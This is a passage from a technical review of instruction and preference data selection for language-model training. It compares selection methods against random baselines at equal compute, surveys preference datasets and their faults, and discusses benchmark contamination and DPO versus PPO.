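Xia and colleagues also ran significance tests, and none showed an advantage over random selection (the lowest p-value was 0.30). But the tests are weak evidence that the methods are no better than random, because they pool scores from benchmarks whose levels can differ by more than 40 points. This variation hides a difference of one or two points between methods. ZIP may well have a real advantage on WildChat, where it beat the random average by 1.3 points for Qwen and 1.2 for Llama.

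LESS also had an unusual target in this study, 1,000 random examples from the pool itself. Its poor results are therefore weak evidence of how it performs with a well-chosen target.

One simple rule, which groups similar examples into clusters and favors long texts within each, did better. With Llama, it scored 3.2 points above random selection on OpenHermes and 2.2 points above on WildChat. With Qwen, the differences were +0.1 and −0.6. However, 10,000 long examples contain more tokens than 10,000 random ones, so training on them takes more computation.

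### Working out an equal cost

Researchers usually estimate compute in floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications. A model with N parameters takes about 2N operations to process one token, because each parameter is involved in one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6N operations per token, because computing the gradients adds roughly 4N.

Suppose a scoring model with M parameters reads a pool of P examples once, and a model with N parameters then trains on the best D of them for E epochs. If examples have the same average length, the cost per token of that length is

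selection and training = 2MP + 6NED

Training on R random examples costs 6NER. Setting the two equal and dividing by 6NE gives

R = D + PM / (3NE)

This is the number of random examples that the selected D must beat. Take a pool of 100,000 examples of 500 tokens each and an 8-billion-parameter model that trains for one epoch, unless the table says otherwise. Costs are in units of 10¹⁷ operations:

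| Selection | Scoring | Training | Random examples for the same total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 10,000, 8B scorer | 8.0 | 2.4 | 43,333 |
| Keep 10,000, 0.8B scorer | 0.8 | 2.4 | 13,333 |
| Keep 50,000, 8B scorer | 8.0 | 12.0 | 83,333 |
| Keep 10,000, 8B scorer, three epochs | 8.0 | 7.2 | 21,111 |
| Keep 10,000, gradients from an 8B scorer | 24.0 | 2.4 | 110,000 |

In the last row, scoring alone takes as much compute as training on the whole pool, because computing a gradient takes the same 6N operations as a training step. Selection is then worthwhile only if the 10,000 examples produce a better model than all 100,000 would, or if several projects share the scores.

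In the other rows, the answer depends on how quickly random data improves the model. Suppose each doubling of the random data adds one point. Going from 10,000 examples to 43,333 is 2.1 doublings, so the selected data must beat a random set of equal size by more than 2.1 points. With the 0.8B scorer, a lead of more than 0.4 points is enough. If extra random data adds nothing because the pool is very repetitive, any real lead at equal size is enough.

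When a method keeps more of the pool, scoring accounts for a smaller share of the total compute, but selection also has less room to help, because a subset containing 90% of the pool can't differ much from a random 90%.

### How large the trained model must be

Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, built this accounting into the goal itself. Earlier work looked for the best subset of at most K examples. They look for the subset S that gives the best model, subject to

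cost of training on S + cost of scoring every example in the pool ≤ K

where K is now a total amount of computation. They trained more than 600 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on shares of a pool of about 270,000 instruction examples, from 2.5% up to the whole pool, for one epoch.

Besides random sampling, they tested four methods that need very different amounts of compute. BM25, a formula that search engines use to measure word overlap, needs almost none, and similarity under a small embedding model needs a little. Perplexity from a 7B model takes 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, and LESS takes 8.3 × 10¹⁸. By their figures, training a 7B model on the entire pool for one epoch takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁸, so selecting with LESS takes 1.8 times as much compute as training on all the data.

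When Yin and Rush counted only training compute, LESS was consistently the best method. When they also counted the compute used for scoring, BM25 and the small embedding model gave the best results for the compute at 7B and 13B. Perplexity and LESS became competitive only when a 7B model selected the data for a 70B one. In that setting, computing the LESS scores took about 17% of the compute of one training epoch on the full pool.

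From curves fitted to the 7B and 13B runs, they estimate that the trained model must be about 5 times as large as the scoring model for perplexity to pay, and about 10 times as large for gradients. The curves have the form

performance = P₀ + (P_max − P₀) × (1 − exp(−λ × C / C_full))

where P₀ is the untrained model's performance, P_max is the highest it can reach, C is the cost so far, C_full is the cost of training on the full pool and λ is how quickly the method turns computation into performance. The underlying model assumes that every method ends at the same ceiling, the performance from the full pool. A method that removes harmful examples could exceed that ceiling, and would then pay at a smaller ratio. The 70B runs agree with the estimates, but 5 and 10 are rough figures for one pool and one epoch, and the formula for R shows that more epochs would lower them.

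Reusing scores across tasks also reduces the selection compute per task. LESS computes the pool's gradients once and can compare them with many targets. With a 7B model and MMLU as the target, Yin and Rush found that LESS had to be used for 10 tasks to match the best methods that need less compute, and for 20 to outperform them.

### Selecting from 5.8 million examples

The case for selection is strongest where the pool is huge. Ivison and colleagues started from the source datasets of Tülu 2, an open instruction-tuned model, and left out the usual downsampling, which gave them 5.8 million examples. They also drew a smaller pool of 200,000 from these. For each of seven tests, every method picked 10,000 examples and they trained a separate Llama 2 7B model. The averages were:

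| Method | From 200,000 | From 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |
| GTR embeddings | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| NV-Embed embeddings | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Middle perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 |

RDS+ is a similarity method that represents each text by an average of the language model's last-layer activations, with more weight on later tokens. LESS scored 44.2 on the smaller pool, but calculating its gradients for the larger pool required too much compute.

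IFD and perplexity got worse with the larger pool, even though it includes everything in the smaller one, probably because the 10,000 selected examples are the top 5% of the smaller pool but only the top 0.2% of the larger one. If the most extreme scores belong to odd or broken examples, a larger pool contains more of them. For RDS+, by contrast, a more extreme score means a closer match to the target.

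Most of RDS+'s 9.4-point lead over balanced random sampling comes from two tests: AlpacaEval, where it led by 24.5 points, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where it led by 17.4. It led by only 2 to 3 points on MMLU and the reasoning test BBH. RDS+ also had query examples from each test's distribution, so its lead reflects both the method and the benefit of knowing the target.

Two further experiments help to separate them. When Ivison and colleagues selected one set of 326,000 examples for all seven tests, RDS+ scored 50.9 and balanced random 47.5. RDS+ still scored 50.4 with query examples from Arena Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts unconnected with the seven tests, but only 47.8 with queries from WildChat. When they repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and the Tülu 3 data pool, RDS+ scored 76.1 and balanced random 74.7, but RDS+ fell to 67.3 with Arena Hard queries,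 which shows that it can do much worse than random selection when it lacks examples of the target.

Whether selection beats random sampling at equal compute depends on how many examples are kept. The RDS+ paper's compute formula counts two epochs of training and two scoring passes over the pool. By that formula, the compute needed to select and train on 10,000 examples is enough to train on 1.95 million random ones, 195 times as many. For 326,000 selected examples, the random set would be 2.27 million, or 7 times as many. In the paper's experiments, RDS+ became worth its extra compute at about 326,000 examples, and above that it beat random sampling by about two points on average while using less compute. The paper doesn't explain the second scoring pass. With only one pass, the random set matching 326,000 selected examples would shrink to 1.3 million, and RDS+ would become worthwhile at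 a smaller selection size.

Training on 10,000 examples took half an hour on one H100 GPU, while scoring the Tülu 3 pool took 87 hours. Training on 2.5 million examples took nearly 500 GPU-hours, so scoring adds a modest amount of compute at that scale.

### Gradient features and small budgets

A selection method combines a way of representing examples with a rule for choosing among them, and most papers change both at once. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately. They selected 500, 1,000, 2,500, 5,000 or 10,000 examples from about 198,000, trained Llama 2 7B on each selection with three seeds, and compared the results with those from three random draws at each size.

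The first comparison varied the representation while keeping the same selection rule, round-robin, which cycles through the query examples. The gradient features from LESS scored best on three of five tasks, RDS+ scored best on GSM8K, and random sampling was competitive on the coding task at larger sizes. Random sampling usually lost at small sizes and caught up as the selection grew.

They then kept the gradient features fixed and varied the selection rule. Round-robin did well at small sizes, while rules based on optimal transport, which are designed to match the whole distribution of the query set, did better at large ones. The rule from the original LESS paper did worst. It takes the examples with the highest similarity to any query example, so it can select only examples that match a few queries and neglect the rest. A disappointing result for LESS may therefore be due to its selection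 rule, even if its gradient features are good.

Nayak and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much the subset closest to the query set can improve on a random one. Part of the limit shrinks in proportion to B^(−1/d), where B is the number of examples and d is the number of dimensions in the representation. This fits the pattern in their experiments but hardly explains it, because with the 8,192 dimensions of their gradient features, going from 500 examples to 10,000 reduces this term by less than 0.04%. They note that the data may occupy far fewer dimensions, which would make the term shrink faster. The proof also assumes a kind of loss surface that neural networks don't have, so the experiments are better evidence that the advantage fades.

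The results are less stable than the averages suggest. With another candidate pool, RDS+ and ordinary embeddings often matched or beat the gradient features. For Qwen3 4B on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the model with no extra training beat the models trained on selected data. Comparing the selection methods only with each other would not have shown that none of them was worth using in this case.

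Small scoring models may make gradient features worthwhile when total compute is held equal. Two models with 135 million parameters, about a fiftieth of the size of Llama 2 7B, chose data that matched or beat random sampling on every task. At some sizes, their selections were better than Llama's. The similarly small Pythia 160M often did no better than random, so developers can't assume that every small model will work.

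### Newer methods that beat random sampling

Some recent selection papers report clear gains over a random baseline with everything else equal. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence*, have the model answer each instruction five times and measure how widely the answers spread and in how many directions. Their method, ADG, sorts the instructions into 1,000 clusters and keeps those with the most varied answers in each. They selected 10,000 examples from each of three pools, trained two models with one recipe and averaged five seeds:

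| Model and pool | Full pool | Random | ADG | ADG minus random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 47.2 | 46.1 | 50.9 | +4.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, WizardLM | 49.6 | 48.0 | 51.7 | +3.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, CoT | 40.2 | 38.7 | 45.1 | +6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 64.0 | 66.8 | 69.1 | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, WizardLM | 63.3 | 64.7 | 67.6 | +2.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, CoT | 59.4 | 60.1 | 62.7 | +2.6 |

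The seven rival methods in the same experiments beat random sampling in 28 of 42 comparisons. That is a better record than in the million-example study, perhaps because these pools hold only 52,000 to 100,000 examples.

The Qwen rows show why beating the full pool proves little about a selection method. On Alpaca-GPT4, ADG led the full pool by 5.0 points, but a random sample of 10,000 led it by 2.7, so more than half of the apparent gain came from using less data. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* has the same problem in its main results, which compare five selection methods, each keeping at most 10% of the data, with training on the full pool. All five win in every pairing of model and pool. A random 10% might win too, but the comparison doesn't include one.

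Li and colleagues match the number of examples but not the compute. Scoring the 52,000 instructions in Alpaca-GPT4 takes roughly twice as many operations as training for three epochs on the 10,000 that ADG keeps, assuming that every sampled answer runs to the limit of 180 tokens and an average training example has 250. The compute for scoring and training together would be enough to train on about 31,000 random examples. ADG would probably still do better, because it beats training on the full pool, which takes even more compute. In practice the gap in running time could be larger than the gap in operations, since models generate text one token at a time.

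A more serious worry is that ADG is sensitive to its settings. On Llama and Alpaca-GPT4, it scored 50.9 with 1,000 clusters but only 46.2 with 500 and 45.9 with 2,000, about the same as random sampling. Raising the sampling temperature from 1.4 to 2.0, which makes the answers more random, lowered the score to 42.9. If these tests guided the choice of settings, the 50.9 partly reflects picking the best of several scores. The gains on the other two pools and on Qwen are better evidence for ADG.

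### Coverage as the strength of random sampling

A random subset has roughly the same mix of topics and styles as its pool, while a method that ranks examples by a score may take nearly all of them from a few topics or styles. Xia and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they made the cross-entropy method choose examples from many clusters, its average score on OpenHermes rose by 3.2 points for Qwen and 4.9 for Llama, though it still scored slightly below random selection.

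*Rethinking Data Selection* (Pandia, Misra and Ettinger, 2026) tests the idea more directly. It compares random sampling with five measures of difficulty on three question-answering datasets, using Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B and keeping from 1% to 75% of the data. One measure is perplexity. Three others track each example during training, recording the model's average confidence in the right answer, how much that confidence varies, and how much the gradients vary. The fifth compares a model trained normally with one trained without the questions. Random sampling was often as good as the best of the five, and sometimes better.

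The difficulty scores other than perplexity also take 9 to 18 times as much compute as perplexity, because they require training a model on the full dataset first. A developer who has computed them therefore already has a model trained on all the data.

To measure coverage, Pandia and colleagues grouped the data into clusters and calculated how much a subset's distribution over the clusters differed from the full dataset's. Subsets with larger differences gave lower accuracy, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. These figures probably overstate the role of coverage because they combine subsets of all sizes, and a larger subset will both resemble the full dataset more closely and train a better model. Correlations among subsets of one size would be more informative.

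They also built a selection method from the idea, which divides the data into as many clusters as it needs examples and picks one example at random from each. On the three question-answering datasets, it performed about as well as random sampling. On 50,000 examples from the more varied Tülu 3 mixture, it beat random sampling in 11 of 15 comparisons across three tests and five subset sizes, tied one and lost three, with an average lead of 0.7 points. The differences varied most on HumanEval, from −4.7 to +3.8 points, but this coding test has only 164 problems, so chance alone could produce differences that large. The steadiest gains were on MMLU, at 0.2 to 1.4 points.

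Coverage can't fully explain what makes data good, because RDS+ and the gradient methods succeed while leaving most of the pool uncovered. A developer with a known target wants the examples closest to it. When there is no known target, a sample that represents the whole pool is a sensible default, and random sampling provides it with very little computation.

### Random baselines for preference pairs

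Two of the reward-margin studies included a random baseline of equal size. The compute formula applies to them with only small changes. DPO takes about 8N operations per token: 6N for the model being trained and 2N for its frozen copy.

Deng and colleagues' BeeS runs every pair through one 8B model and two 3B models. Selecting 6,000 of UltraFeedback's roughly 60,000 pairs takes about 2.2 times as much computation as training an 8B model on them for two epochs. Selection and training together use enough computation to train on about 20,000 random pairs instead. If the win rate rises steadily with the number of random pairs, 20,000 would give a win rate between the 12.3% from 6,000 random pairs and the 17.3% from the full pool. BeeS, at 19.5%, would then beat random selection at equal computation. This is only an interpolation between single runs, though, and a shorter DPO run sometimes beats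 a longer one.

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection* reports a much smaller gain to justify the compute used for selection, since its method beat random selection by only about one point at equal size. Selecting 10% of the pairs would use as much compute as training the 8B model for its single epoch on a random 60%, if the aligned model and the reference model that score the pool are both that large. On UltraFeedback, the full set did as well as the selected 10%, so training on a random 60% would probably erase the gain.

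These counts don't include the cost of labeling. When people still have to compare the responses, each pair may cost far more to label than to train on, so a method that picks the right prompts before labeling could save money overall even if its scoring is expensive. For pools that already have labels, such as UltraFeedback, computation is the main expense. Training the same 8B model on 20,000 random pairs, with three seeds, would replace the interpolation for BeeS with a measurement.

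## Which starting datasets to use, and how they overlap with the tests

Even with a fair recipe and a random baseline, the choice of candidate pool can decide the result. Suppose a method flags 80% of wrongly labeled pairs and 10% of correctly labeled ones, then flips the label of every flagged pair. In a pool where 25% of the labels are wrong, this halves the error rate to 12.5%. In a pool where only 2% are wrong, it raises the error rate to 10.2%, because the method flips far more correct labels than wrong ones.

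Wrong labels are only one possible fault, and other faults need other treatments:

| Fault in the pool | What can help | What can't |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Removing or flipping pairs that reward models contradict | Choosing prompts by their tags |
| Weak prompts | Filtering on prompt quality | Flipping labels |
| Two bad responses | Removing the pair or writing new responses | Flipping labels |
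| Duplicates | Keeping one copy of each | Scoring each pair on its own, since copies get equal scores |
| Narrow coverage | Adding data from elsewhere | Any selection from the same pool |

A severe flaw in the starting dataset can make a simple curation method look very effective. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) found that 46% of the instruction dataset open-instruct-v1 was redundant, because it includes the same older dataset twice, once directly and once through another dataset built on it. Almost any method that avoids repeats would do well there, but the gain would be weak evidence of how the method performs on other data.

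### Four widely used preference datasets

Yeh and Li describe where PrefCleanBench's four datasets came from. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) discusses the faults of several of them and introduces a newer dataset.

| Dataset | Pairs (training, test) | Labels from | Prompts and responses | Known faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 160,800, 8,552 | Crowd workers | Crowd workers' conversations with three Anthropic models | Weak models, simple prompts, limited quality control |
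| UltraFeedback | 54,825, 6,092 | GPT-4 | Prompts from public datasets, responses from 17 models | GPT-4's biases, single-turn only, contains test questions |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 72,996, 8,109 | People and AI together | Language models wrote both, across 19 categories of harm | Covers only harmful requests |
| HelpSteer2 | 8,677, 448 | Three to five people per item | Mostly prompts that ChatGPT users shared, responses from models and people | Small, some weak prompts, no coding or multilingual prompts |

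Some apparent label errors come from combining data labelled under different instructions. Anthropic-HH has a helpful half, in which workers chose the more helpful response, and a harmless half, in which they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the less harmful response. Yeh and Li merge the halves. A reward model that scores helpfulness may then rank two responses differently from a label that was correct under the worker's instructions.

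UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, so their quality depends on its judgement. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 picks the better response 86.0% of the time on RewardBench, a test for reward models, and that it tends to prefer its own responses and those of models trained to imitate it. A curation method that uses a GPT model as its judge may share this preference and leave the affected labels uncorrected.

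The name "UltraFeedback" covers several datasets. The original has four responses per prompt, a version made for Tulu 3 has two, and Yeh and Li use a third version that other developers had already converted into pairs. Two papers can both report cleaning "UltraFeedback" but start from different pairs, so each needs to name the exact version.

These datasets are still used despite their age. *TPMM-DPO* (2026), for example, trains on the helpful half of Anthropic-HH and uses 1,000 UltraFeedback examples as an additional test.

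### Older responses and fresh ones

Most responses in the four datasets come from models much weaker than today's. Researchers call such data off-policy because the model being trained didn't generate it. With on-policy data, the model generates several responses to each prompt just before training, and a reward model or a judge ranks them.

The difference matters because DPO changes the probabilities of the responses in the data. If a current model would almost never write either response in an old pair, learning to prefer one may have little effect on its usual answers. Fresh responses contain the mistakes the model makes. But they can't include an answer better than the model can produce, while an archive may include better answers from a stronger model. This difference probably explains part of the conflict over chosen responses and reward margins.

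Generating fresh responses for each base model makes curation methods harder to compare, because changing the model also changes the data. And if a reward model produced the labels, a cleaning method that uses the same reward model will find nothing to correct.

Researchers can reduce both problems by generating the responses once from the starting model, storing them, and labelling them with a judge that none of the curation methods uses. To choose prompts, they can follow the example of Pan and colleagues, who kept 41,633 prompts that appear in two versions of UltraFeedback, dropped any that their base model had seen during SFT, and used the same prompts for both archived and fresh responses.

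### Newer datasets to add

HelpSteer3-Preference, from 2025, is the clearest addition. It has 40,476 pairs, of which 46% are general, 22% coding, 20% multilingual and 12% science and mathematics. The responses come from 17 models that were popular in August 2024. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions labelled the pairs, and those working on the science pairs needed a relevant degree.

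Its annotators agree closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The figure partly reflects filtering, because Wang and colleagues calculated it after keeping the three annotations per pair that agreed best and dropping pairs on which even those three differed widely. A label-cleaning method should find relatively little to correct here, which makes the dataset a good test of whether a method does harm when most labels are already right.

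MultiPref is slightly older but has the disagreement that HelpSteer3-Preference filters out. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes it as 10,461 pairs on 5,323 prompts, where each pair has two labels from experts and two from crowd workers. After very long examples are left out, about 26% of the annotations are ties. Researchers can use MultiPref to check whether a method removes mistakes or just pairs on which reasonable people differ.

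A benchmark could add Dolci-Instruct-DPO, a large mixture released with Olmo 3 in 2025. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists several 2025 collections about writing, such as LitBench, whose labels come from upvotes. Each collection could be a candidate pool or a held-out test, but not both.

Recent data can be less useful for testing a cleaning method if few of its labels are wrong. *RightDiff* (2026), from November, assembles about 109,000 pairs from two existing sources. One is the Skywork collection, whose makers had filtered it by rules and had people verify it. The other is Code-Preference-Pairs, which pairs correct programs with versions that contain deliberately inserted bugs. *RightDiff* then discards the judge's written assessments that contradict the original label. A method that looks for wrong labels would therefore find few in this data.

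### Whole datasets under one recipe

Several studies have trained models on entire datasets with the same settings, and their results help in choosing pools.

In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) compared three SFT mixtures on 14 benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 41.7 before SFT, 51.4 after training on SmolTalk, 50.3 after Tulu and 47.7 after Orca. The mixtures ranked in the same order when used to train a 1.7B model, but SmolTalk led Tulu by only 0.3 points.

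The same paper shows how a quality filter can reduce coverage. Language models rated more than 80% of the prompts in Tulu and SmolTalk good or excellent, so there were few bad ones to remove. The researchers filtered a sample of both datasets, keeping only examples with excellent prompts and high response scores. This changed the mix of tasks as well as the quality. Models trained on the filtered data were better at reasoning but clearly worse at coding than models trained on a larger Tulu sample.

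*When Data is the Algorithm* applies the same approach to five DPO datasets. Djuhera and colleagues started from models already trained on Tulu's SFT data. One of the datasets, ORPO, shares its name with an alignment algorithm. The last three columns are for the Llama model:

| DPO data | Llama 8B, average | Qwen 7B, average | HumanEval (coding) | ARC-C (science) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
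| None | 50.1 | 56.6 | 57.9 | 55.0 | 46.8 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 | 67.2 | 57.9 | 56.8 |
| ORPO | 52.1 | 58.5 | 64.6 | 56.9 | 52.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 | 61.6 | 56.9 | 50.3 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 | 59.2 | 54.5 | 47.4 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 | 70.7 | 45.1 | 56.2 |

Code-Preference-Pairs gave Llama its best coding score but lowered its score on science questions by almost 10 points. On a benchmark with only coding tests, Code-Preference-Pairs would look like the best of the five datasets.

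The datasets also differ in size, so the table doesn't show which has the best pairs. HelpSteer's weak results could come from its small size or from its prompts, 35% of which the raters judged average or worse. Djuhera and colleagues also built UltraMix, a mixture from all five datasets that beats TuluDPO on key benchmarks with 30% fewer pairs. But UltraMix could draw on four sources that TuluDPO didn't have. Comparing UltraMix with random pairs from the same five sources would show how much the selection contributed.

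*OpenDataArena* (2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, is much larger. It covers more than 120 SFT datasets, 22 benchmarks and over 600 training runs on three base models, with the training settings held constant. A track for preference data is planned.

Its dataset rankings for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B have a Spearman correlation of 0.90 in mathematics, 0.35 in science, 0.28 in coding and −0.32 in general abilities. The team suggests that Qwen3 had already learned the material in the general datasets. The negative correlation could also come from how they chose the datasets. For each domain, they compared only datasets that reached a top-50 list. If each base model had its own list, a dataset that did badly on one model stayed in only if it did well on another. With 120 datasets and unrelated rankings, this selection alone would give a correlation of roughly −0.2 to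 −0.4.

The general rankings may therefore be unrelated, not reversed. The agreement in mathematics is more convincing, because it appears despite the selection.

### Test questions inside training data

Contamination occurs when test questions end up in the training data. It often spreads when developers build new datasets from old ones. The OpenDataArena team traced 70 leading datasets back through their sources and produced a graph of 411 datasets joined by 941 links. Language-model agents read each dataset's documentation, papers and blog posts, recorded which sources it used and how, and then repeated the search for each source. People reviewed the uncertain links.

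The graph revealed test sets inside training sets. Li and colleagues, who later extended it to 430 datasets, counted exact matches:

| Training dataset | Test set | Test items found | How they got in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Math-RL-Verified | Omni-MATH | 2,554 of 4,406 (58%) | Directly |
| Caco-1.3M | Omni-MATH | 1,672 of 4,406 (38%) | Through Big-Math and another dataset |
| AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled | Omni-MATH | 1,275 of 4,406 (29%) | Through Big-Math |
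| DeepCoder-Preview | LiveCodeBench v5 | 89 of 101 (88%) | Directly |
| AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled | LiveCodeBench v5 | 45 of 101 (45%) | Through DeepCoder |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | SciBench | 456 of 690 (66%) | Through Open-Platypus |
| UltraFeedback | TruthfulQA | 811 of 817 (99%) | Directly |

AM-Thinking is the top mathematics dataset in OpenDataArena for both Qwen2.5 and Llama, but it contains 29% of the questions in Omni-MATH and 45% of those in LiveCodeBench, two of the arena's own benchmarks. Memorising the Omni-MATH questions could add at most 29 points to that test's score, or about 3 points to the unweighted average of the arena's nine mathematics tests. AM-Thinking raised Qwen's mathematics average by 37.7 points, so the leaked questions can't explain most of that gain. Memorising the LiveCodeBench questions could account for up to 11 of the 18.5 points gained on the average of four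 coding tests, which is enough to cast doubt on AM-Thinking's high coding rank.

Some of UltraFeedback's prompts come from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. *UltraFeedback* (2023) reports removing 48 examples after a search for 13-word sequences shared with three other test sets, and advises users to check for overlap with their own tests.

There is little evidence that these questions inflate scores when a model trains on the whole dataset. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), training on the 811 TruthfulQA prompts alone left truthfulness at 55.7, slightly below the 56.6 before training, while training on all of UltraFeedback raised it to 69.3. In the five-dataset comparison, UltraFeedback raised Llama's TruthfulQA score by only 3.4 points, while TuluDPO raised it by 9.9. *SmolTulu* (2024) reports 0.61% contamination with TruthfulQA in the preference mixture for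 Tulu 3 8B. But training on 811 pairs is a very short run, and these results don't show what happens when a selection method concentrates the questions in a small subset.

### How a selector can gain unfairly

If every method trains on the full pool, leaked questions affect them all alike, but if each method selects a subset, some subsets can contain far more leaked questions than others. A random 6,000 pairs from UltraFeedback would contain about 80 of the TruthfulQA questions, while a method that selects prompts resembling TruthfulQA could include all 811. If seeing a question in training raised accuracy on it by 20 points, training on the random subset would raise the test score by about 2 points and training on the selected one by almost 20, even if the selection method had no other merit.

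A filter for prompt quality might favour benchmark questions even without access to the test, because these questions tend to be clear and self-contained.

Selection can also raise a test score without any leaked questions, by changing the mix of sources. When *Unpacking DPO and PPO* used only UltraFeedback's ShareGPT prompts, which come from ChatGPT users, the instruction-following score rose from 44.2 to 50.3 and the safety score fell from 91.8 to 87.5. A method that happened to select mostly these prompts would look good on a chat benchmark and poor on a safety benchmark. The chat gain is useful to a developer who wants a better chat model, but it isn't evidence that the method finds better data in general. Testing several abilities would expose this trade-off, but dealing with memorisation requires removing the leaked questions.

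### Checking for overlap before curation

Researchers should remove test questions from the pool before applying any curation method. If they instead remove them from each selected subset afterwards, the methods lose different numbers of pairs, and any scores or gradients computed from the original pool will already reflect the test questions.

A script can easily find exact copies by putting every prompt in lower case, removing punctuation and spacing, and comparing the results with the test prompts. For near-copies, the usual check is to search for a shared run of n words, called an n-gram. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that 8-gram matching revealed overlaps between UltraFeedback and TruthfulQA, and between WildChat and safety tests. The WildChat overlap matters for HelpSteer3-Preference because its general and science prompts come from WildChat.

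A 13-gram search looks for shared runs of 13 words, so it can't find a ten-word question even if the pool contains an exact copy. Searching for shorter runs catches more copies but also flags harmless common phrases, so someone has to check the matches.

Both checks miss reworded test questions. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that the training data for its model, Soofi S, contained paraphrased items from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The scores rose slowly during training, as they would with real improvement, so routine monitoring didn't reveal the problem. The developers now check which parts of each source dataset are meant for training and search the final mixture for n-gram matches. The first measure helps more against paraphrases, because a reworded question may share no long run of words with the original. Comparing embeddings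 and having a person or a language model read the closest matches would also help.

Checking a pool's ancestry can catch reworded test questions without comparing any text. If the pool descends from a dataset built on a test set, researchers can examine the data that came from that dataset or leave out the test. But the check depends on developers documenting their sources honestly and completely. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) also points out that people soon copy new tests into forums, code repositories and derivative datasets, which makes the tests hard to avoid.

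A test split drawn from the pool itself can also overlap with the training data. *Natural Language Processing* (2026), a research course, advises splitting by prompt or conversation so that related pairs stay on the same side. *ResponseRank* instead shuffled MultiPref's pairs and held out 2,000 of the 9,846 that remained after length filtering. MultiPref has about two pairs per prompt, and if a test pair shares its prompt with one other pair, there is about an 80% chance that the other pair is in the training set.

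The models used in a comparison may also have been trained on the data. One of the six reward models in PrefCleanBench's committee comes from Skywork, whose preference collection includes HelpSteer2 data. That model had probably trained on some of the labels it was supposed to check, which would make it less likely to vote against them. Base models can also have learned test questions before the comparison begins. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports that contamination rose sharply within a month, including in base models. Using the same base model for every method keeps the comparison even, but if the model has largely memorised a test, better data can raise its score only slightly.

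### Choosing pools that a method can't fit by luck

When there are few pools, a useless method can appear to work on all of them by chance. Suppose a method has no real effect, so it has an even chance of beating the uncleaned data on each pool. It will win on all four of PrefCleanBench's datasets one time in 16. If 13 such methods are tested and their results are independent, the chance that at least one wins on all four is 57%. With eight pools, that chance falls to 5%.

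The pools have to be largely independent for a comparison across them to work. UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and part of HelpSteer3-Preference all take prompts from ShareGPT, so a method that suits those prompts has an advantage in all three. Researchers should find the prompts that appear in more than one pool and assign each to a single pool.

The pools should also have different main faults. One possible set is:

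| Candidate pool | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH, with its two halves kept separate | Doubtful labels and weak responses |
| UltraFeedback without the TruthfulQA questions | Labels from a language model |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Safety data, including pairs of two unsafe responses |
| HelpSteer2 | Weak prompts in a small pool |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Whether the method harms data that is already good |
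| MultiPref | Disagreement between annotators |
| Dolci-Instruct-DPO | A large, recent mixture |
| Fresh responses to new prompts | The model's own mistakes |

None of these pools comes with a list of its wrong labels. *TPMM-DPO* flips a random share of the labels in its training data to test how well its algorithm handles noise, and a benchmark could do the same to a copy of HelpSteer3-Preference. Because researchers would know which labels they had flipped, they could count how many each method finds and how many good pairs it discards. Random flips are easier to detect than real mistakes, which tend to occur where the two responses are close in quality, so the flipped copy should supplement the other pools, not replace them.

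The last pool in the table should stay hidden while researchers develop their methods. They would choose every setting, including cut-offs, on the first seven pools, publish the code, and then run each method unchanged on the eighth.

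## Whether a result carries over to another algorithm or base model

A hidden dataset tests whether a curation method works on new data, but the method could still fail with a different alignment algorithm or base model. Most of the experiments on preference pairs used DPO or a closely related algorithm, often with only one or two base models, so developers who train with PPO have little direct evidence to rely on.

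### How the same pairs enter DPO and PPO

DPO trains the model on the pairs directly, while PPO uses them only to train its reward model. The prompts to which the model writes new responses under PPO often come from the preference dataset, but they don't have to. Each kind of curation therefore changes different things under the two algorithms:

| Curation step | Effect in DPO | Effect in PPO |
|---|---|---|
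| Flip a label | Reverses the direction of training on both responses | Changes the reward model only |
| Remove a pair | Removes the prompt and both responses | Changes the reward model, and also the prompts if PPO takes them from the same set |
| Replace a response | Changes the text that the model trains on | Changes the reward model only |
| Select prompts | Changes which pairs the model trains on | Can change the reward model, PPO's prompts or both |

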